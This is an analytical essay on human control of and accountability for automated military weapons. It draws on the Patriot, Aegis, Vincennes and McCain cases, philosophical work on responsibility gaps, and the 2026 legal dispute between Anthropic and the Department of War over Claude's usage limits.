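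The cruiser's IFF had failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report those failures up the chain of command. Link 16, the data network that aircraft and ships use to share their positions and identities, had been down for about three hours that evening. Watchstanders assumed that both systems were working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar malfunctions it then describes.

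The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasized human causes: too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A ten-day joint exercise planned before the deployment was cut to two days because there was no refuelling ship. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strike and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

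When the investigation report was released, a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Another officer said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, so the sum doesn't measure how much of this shootdown was due to the Aegis software.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the software in more detail. His details are less certain, because he wrote in February 2025, before the report came out, and relied on unnamed people. By his account, Aegis automatically queries a target's encrypted IFF before any launch and blocks the shot if it receives a friendly reply, which should have restrained the crew. But three types of identification message kept getting stuck in the software, and nobody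 had told the ship about the fault. One operator got a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but seems to have reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that report also got stuck.

The incident also challenges McLemore's conference remark. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain awareness, the condition under which McLemore would have considered unrestrained AI. A faster Aegis would have lacked the same identifications and might have fired on the third jet too. Handing control to the machine makes more sense when there are too many missiles for people to follow than when their sensors and data links have failed, because then the machine probably lacks the same information.

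### What people can supervise

Hawley's experience with Patriot supports both sides of the trade-off. First, he thinks people are very poor at supervising fast automation. They have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and understand the wider situation well enough to know when to step in. People who have only been watching are slower to notice something unusual and slower to regain control. Simulators are of limited help, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to train for. US policy has for decades required "positive human control" of such systems, but Hawley writes that nobody ever defined this clearly, and that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

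Hawley still accepts automatic fire. A large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot or watched so closely that they kept interrupting the system. He counts both behaviors as under-trusting the automation, the opposite of the Army's mistake in 2003.

Switching between the two settings is also risky. Operators lose skills they seldom use, so a crew that normally leaves everything to the computer will be out of practice when somebody restrains it. A crew that has always had to approve each shot won't have learned when the unrestrained system goes wrong. Hawley recommends building trust gradually, one type of situation at a time, and training crews on difficult cases instead of rote drills.

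He also thinks the major problem with Patriot's automatic mode is that it is mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. A single order to unrestrain a ship's defences would have the same weakness. Commanders could choose a setting for each type of target, as Patriot crews did in 2003 when they used automatic mode for ballistic missiles. A carrier group might unrestrain its defences against tracks too fast to be aircraft and keep a person in charge of everything slower. This would not have saved White, because the false track was of a ballistic missile. It would not have protected the Super Hornets either, because a person was already in charge of that decision.

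## Who certifies the system and who answers for it

Clark and McLemore's other basis for trust is that somebody must always answer for what a weapon does, and this may be the commander who lifts the restraints on it. They think it makes no sense to hold AI morally accountable, because it "cannot sin, tell right from wrong, experience moral injury, or suffer", so responsibility has to fall on the people who oversee it. They also ask for rigorous training, policies that define each commander's authority, and an administrative process that investigates accidents, corrects faults and holds "the right people" accountable.

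Clark and McLemore argue that before a system enters service, trained military operators, rather than the vendors who build it, should certify how capable it is and on what missions commanders may use it. They give no reason for excluding vendors, but there are two obvious ones: a vendor makes money from the sale, and its staff will not be near the weapon when it fails.

"The Devil You Know" uses "operators" for both those who certify a system and those who later run it, though these will often be different people. A test unit might approve a ship's gun years before the sailor who switches it on joins the Navy, and that sailor could then have to answer for the unit's judgement.

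American policy places approval much higher. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot, so a commander could meet the requirement by judging when and where to switch a weapon on.

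### The landmine analogy

Clark and McLemore use minefields as their model for accountability. They write that the US military in South Korea keeps its mines in marked, closely monitored fields. If a mine hurt the wrong person, investigators could identify whoever was in charge.

The comparison with a mine partly works. Nobody decides when a mine explodes, yet it is easy to say who is responsible for it. This is because a mine explodes under whatever presses on it, so the officer who chooses and fences the site has settled almost everything that matters. An AI-enabled weapon sorts objects into targets and non-targets, so its commander can know exactly where it is and what its instructions are without knowing what it will attack. The Patriot interceptor that killed Nathan White in 2003 hit a jet that nobody on the ground had selected.

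The fence in Korea also makes people safer than naming the officer in charge does. An equivalent for an AI weapon would be a limit on where and when it operates, such as only in a stretch of sea that friendly aircraft have left. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had no such limit.

### Three questions after an accident

Clark and McLemore want investigators to ask whether people used the appropriate AI, whether they used it correctly in appropriate circumstances, and whether it did anything unexpected. The failures they have in mind are a commander misunderstanding a system and choosing the wrong one, an operator going beyond the validated tactics, and testers missing a design flaw. White's death is a fair test of these questions because Clark and McLemore chose Patriot as their opening case, even though its software was not AI in the modern sense.

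**Was the appropriate AI used?** Automatic mode suited ballistic missiles but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The commanders who kept the batteries in automatic are responsible for that choice, and before them the developers who adapted the mode's logic from a system built for nuclear war. Hawley had also warned the Army in 1992, in an unpublished paper on the human side of automated air defence. He urged system and training developers to be cautious with automatic mode, but "got nowhere". After the war, a senior warrant officer from the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

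**Was it employed correctly?** It was not, because the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready without meaning to fire. But commanders had improvised the standby arrangement only days earlier, after the loss of the Tornado. According to Hawley, the Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 war. Answering the question therefore also means examining the decisions of the people who devised the arrangement and of whoever decided that crews needed less preparation.

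Whether the system acted unexpectedly depends on who was doing the expecting. The false missile track surprised the crew, but the designers had intended the system to fire at a reported missile in automatic mode. In *Machine Failing*, Ding grants that the false tracks fit the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures in complex systems are inevitable. On that view, the false tracks were relatively unpredictable and would have been difficult to find during development. If so, nobody may deserve blame for that part of the accident.

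The questions help investigators identify the designers, trainers, commanders and crew involved, but not divide responsibility among them. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not designed Patriot, shortened the training or chosen to put the launchers on standby.

### Blame without control

Hawley objected to the reprimand because the crew had done what the Army taught it. The same objection applies more broadly to the essay, which could assign blame to people who had little control.

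The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when automation fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

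Ding found something similar in the Navy's investigation after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's Aegis combat system. The references to the captain prove little, since any report on a ship's decision to fire would name its captain often. The omission of RCA matters more because of what one of its engineers, Matt Jaffe, had said in the 1970s.

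Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He wanted the display to show how quickly an aircraft's altitude was changing, and argued about it with his boss until he was "literally screaming". The display went into service without this feature. In combat, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on scratch pads. The Vincennes crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. A better display might not have saved the aircraft, since investigators also blamed stress, but the investigation should have considered it.

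Developers received more scrutiny after the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode. This allowed crew in different parts of the ship to take over the steering, and they became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. According to Ding, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody accountable for the software, and it kept the same contractor, Northrop Grumman, to redesign the controls.

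In these cases somebody else could have shared the blame, but two philosophers have argued that with some machines there may be nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning in use. These can come to follow rules that no programmer wrote and that neither maker nor user can predict. Matthias thought that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

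Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), taking the candidates in turn:

- The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the users accepted the risk.
- The commander sends the weapon into battle, but the more autonomous it is, the less the commander's orders determine what it attacks.
- Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.

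Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Clark and McLemore agree that the machine cannot be responsible but conclude that people must be. This doesn't follow, because the need for a responsible person does not show that there is one.

### Whether training and command authority answer the objection

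Clark and McLemore have a reasonable reply, though they do not spell it out. Besides naming someone responsible, they want operators to understand the system, commanders to keep it to tasks that it has passed tests on, and somebody to correct faults as they appear. If all this happens, the people in charge have much of the knowledge and control that, according to the objection, they lack. A commander who sends a robotic aircraft trained for open sky into congested airspace has knowingly taken a risk, even if nobody could predict the particular collision.

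Responsibility also does not normally require control over every act. Under the law of war, commanders can be held criminally responsible for crimes they did not order if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Navies go further and hold a captain responsible if the ship runs aground while the captain is asleep.

This answers the objection for the kinds of failure a commander could have foreseen. It also weakens Matthias's argument where developers freeze the software before use, since testers can then examine the version that forces will use in war. It does much less for hidden faults, because a commander had no reason to know about a flaw that testers missed, or one they found but never passed on. Command responsibility for war crimes also normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime. When software misreads a radar return, there may be no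 crime for the commander to have prevented.

The reply also depends on militaries providing the training and the information. The Patriot crews had neither in 2003, so by the essay's own standard the tactical director was a poor choice to hold accountable. Ding points out that military operators usually staff boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The administrative process that Clark and McLemore call for would need investigators free to trace a fault back to the contract.

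Clark and McLemore use "accountable" to cover two things that would be better kept apart. It can be fair to make a captain explain an accident, give up command and help prevent the next one, even if the captain could not have avoided it. Punishing the captain as a wrongdoer requires more evidence of fault. The essay justifies accountability as a way to keep the public's trust, but this makes it easy to confuse the two, because a reprimand for one officer might reassure the public while the flaw remained in every other battery.

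### What operators and vendors know

The naval cases support Clark and McLemore on certification. In a Navy survey after the McCain collision, crews "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. If crews like these had been able to withhold approval of the touch screens, the Navy might have learned this before ten sailors died.

An earlier Patriot failure shows why operators cannot certify a system alone. In February 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Raytheon's software had a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Ding recounts that technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it. The crews knew how they used the computer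 but not that it had this fault, so neither group had enough information to certify the battery on its own.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the US military went to court after disagreeing about limits on AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions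 but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to the Department. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

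The Department objected to a company having the final word. On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to include "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. He told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. Three days later President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The law he cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

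Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, which said that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, Michael traced the second charge to a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. This is the Department's best point, because a ship's commander with 90 seconds to stop a volley of missiles can't telephone a supplier. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policies.

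Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, so the company challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the first statute. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about remote access. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model the Department had deployed. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

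The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The 2–1 majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility.

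On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic has so far won against one designation and lost against the other, and neither decision settles whether Claude is fit for use in a weapon.

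### Who knows the limits, who sets them and who is answerable

Clark and McLemore argue that operators, not vendors, should certify the system. Their rule gives one answer to several questions that the Anthropic dispute separates.

Knowledge of Claude's limits is divided, as knowledge of the system's limits was at Dhahran. Amodei based Anthropic's proposals on the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts or directly observe how the Department uses the models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. In that respect, the Department already does what Clark and McLemore recommended.

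At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both suggested that the Department had reason to be cautious about Claude. The same unpredictability is a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, which was Anthropic's position.

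"All lawful uses" covers anything the law permits, whether or not Claude does it well. "The Devil You Know" (2019) recommends trusting a system only with narrow, anticipated tasks, so an operator who followed it could not certify a general-purpose model for all lawful uses at once. The essay therefore supports Anthropic's caution about autonomous weapons but gives a vendor no authority to impose it.

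An institution can have the authority to limit a model's use without knowing the most about it. Congress can prohibit a use, the Secretary can restrict it, and military testers can refuse to approve it. A vendor can decline to sell on terms it dislikes, and Lin noted that the Department is free to buy from someone else. The case against relying on vendors' limits holds even when a vendor is right about its product, because voters cannot remove its chief executive and a military with five suppliers could have five sets of rules. Anthropic's limits were also weak in practice, because it had no technical means of enforcing them.

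The limit on surveillance is harder for an operator to certify. Tests could measure how often Claude collects more than its user intended, but legislators and courts have to decide how closely a government should be able to watch its own citizens.

In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre argues that militaries need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended. He supports faster adoption but thinks the Pentagon's methods for checking AI will have to catch up. On this view, the Department has its own reasons to set some of the limits it refused to accept from a supplier.

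Responsibility should rest with whoever has the power to decide. A vendor should answer for faults it introduced and known weaknesses it concealed, but it cannot reasonably answer for an operation it could neither see nor stop. The Department insists that operational decisions are its own, so its leaders should answer for them. If a secretary ordered a model used in a weapon after the model's maker had warned in writing that it was not reliable enough, investigators should examine that order first. Clark and McLemore close by demanding that "trained military operators" be accountable for their systems' actions, which could lead investigators to focus on the sergeant at the console instead.
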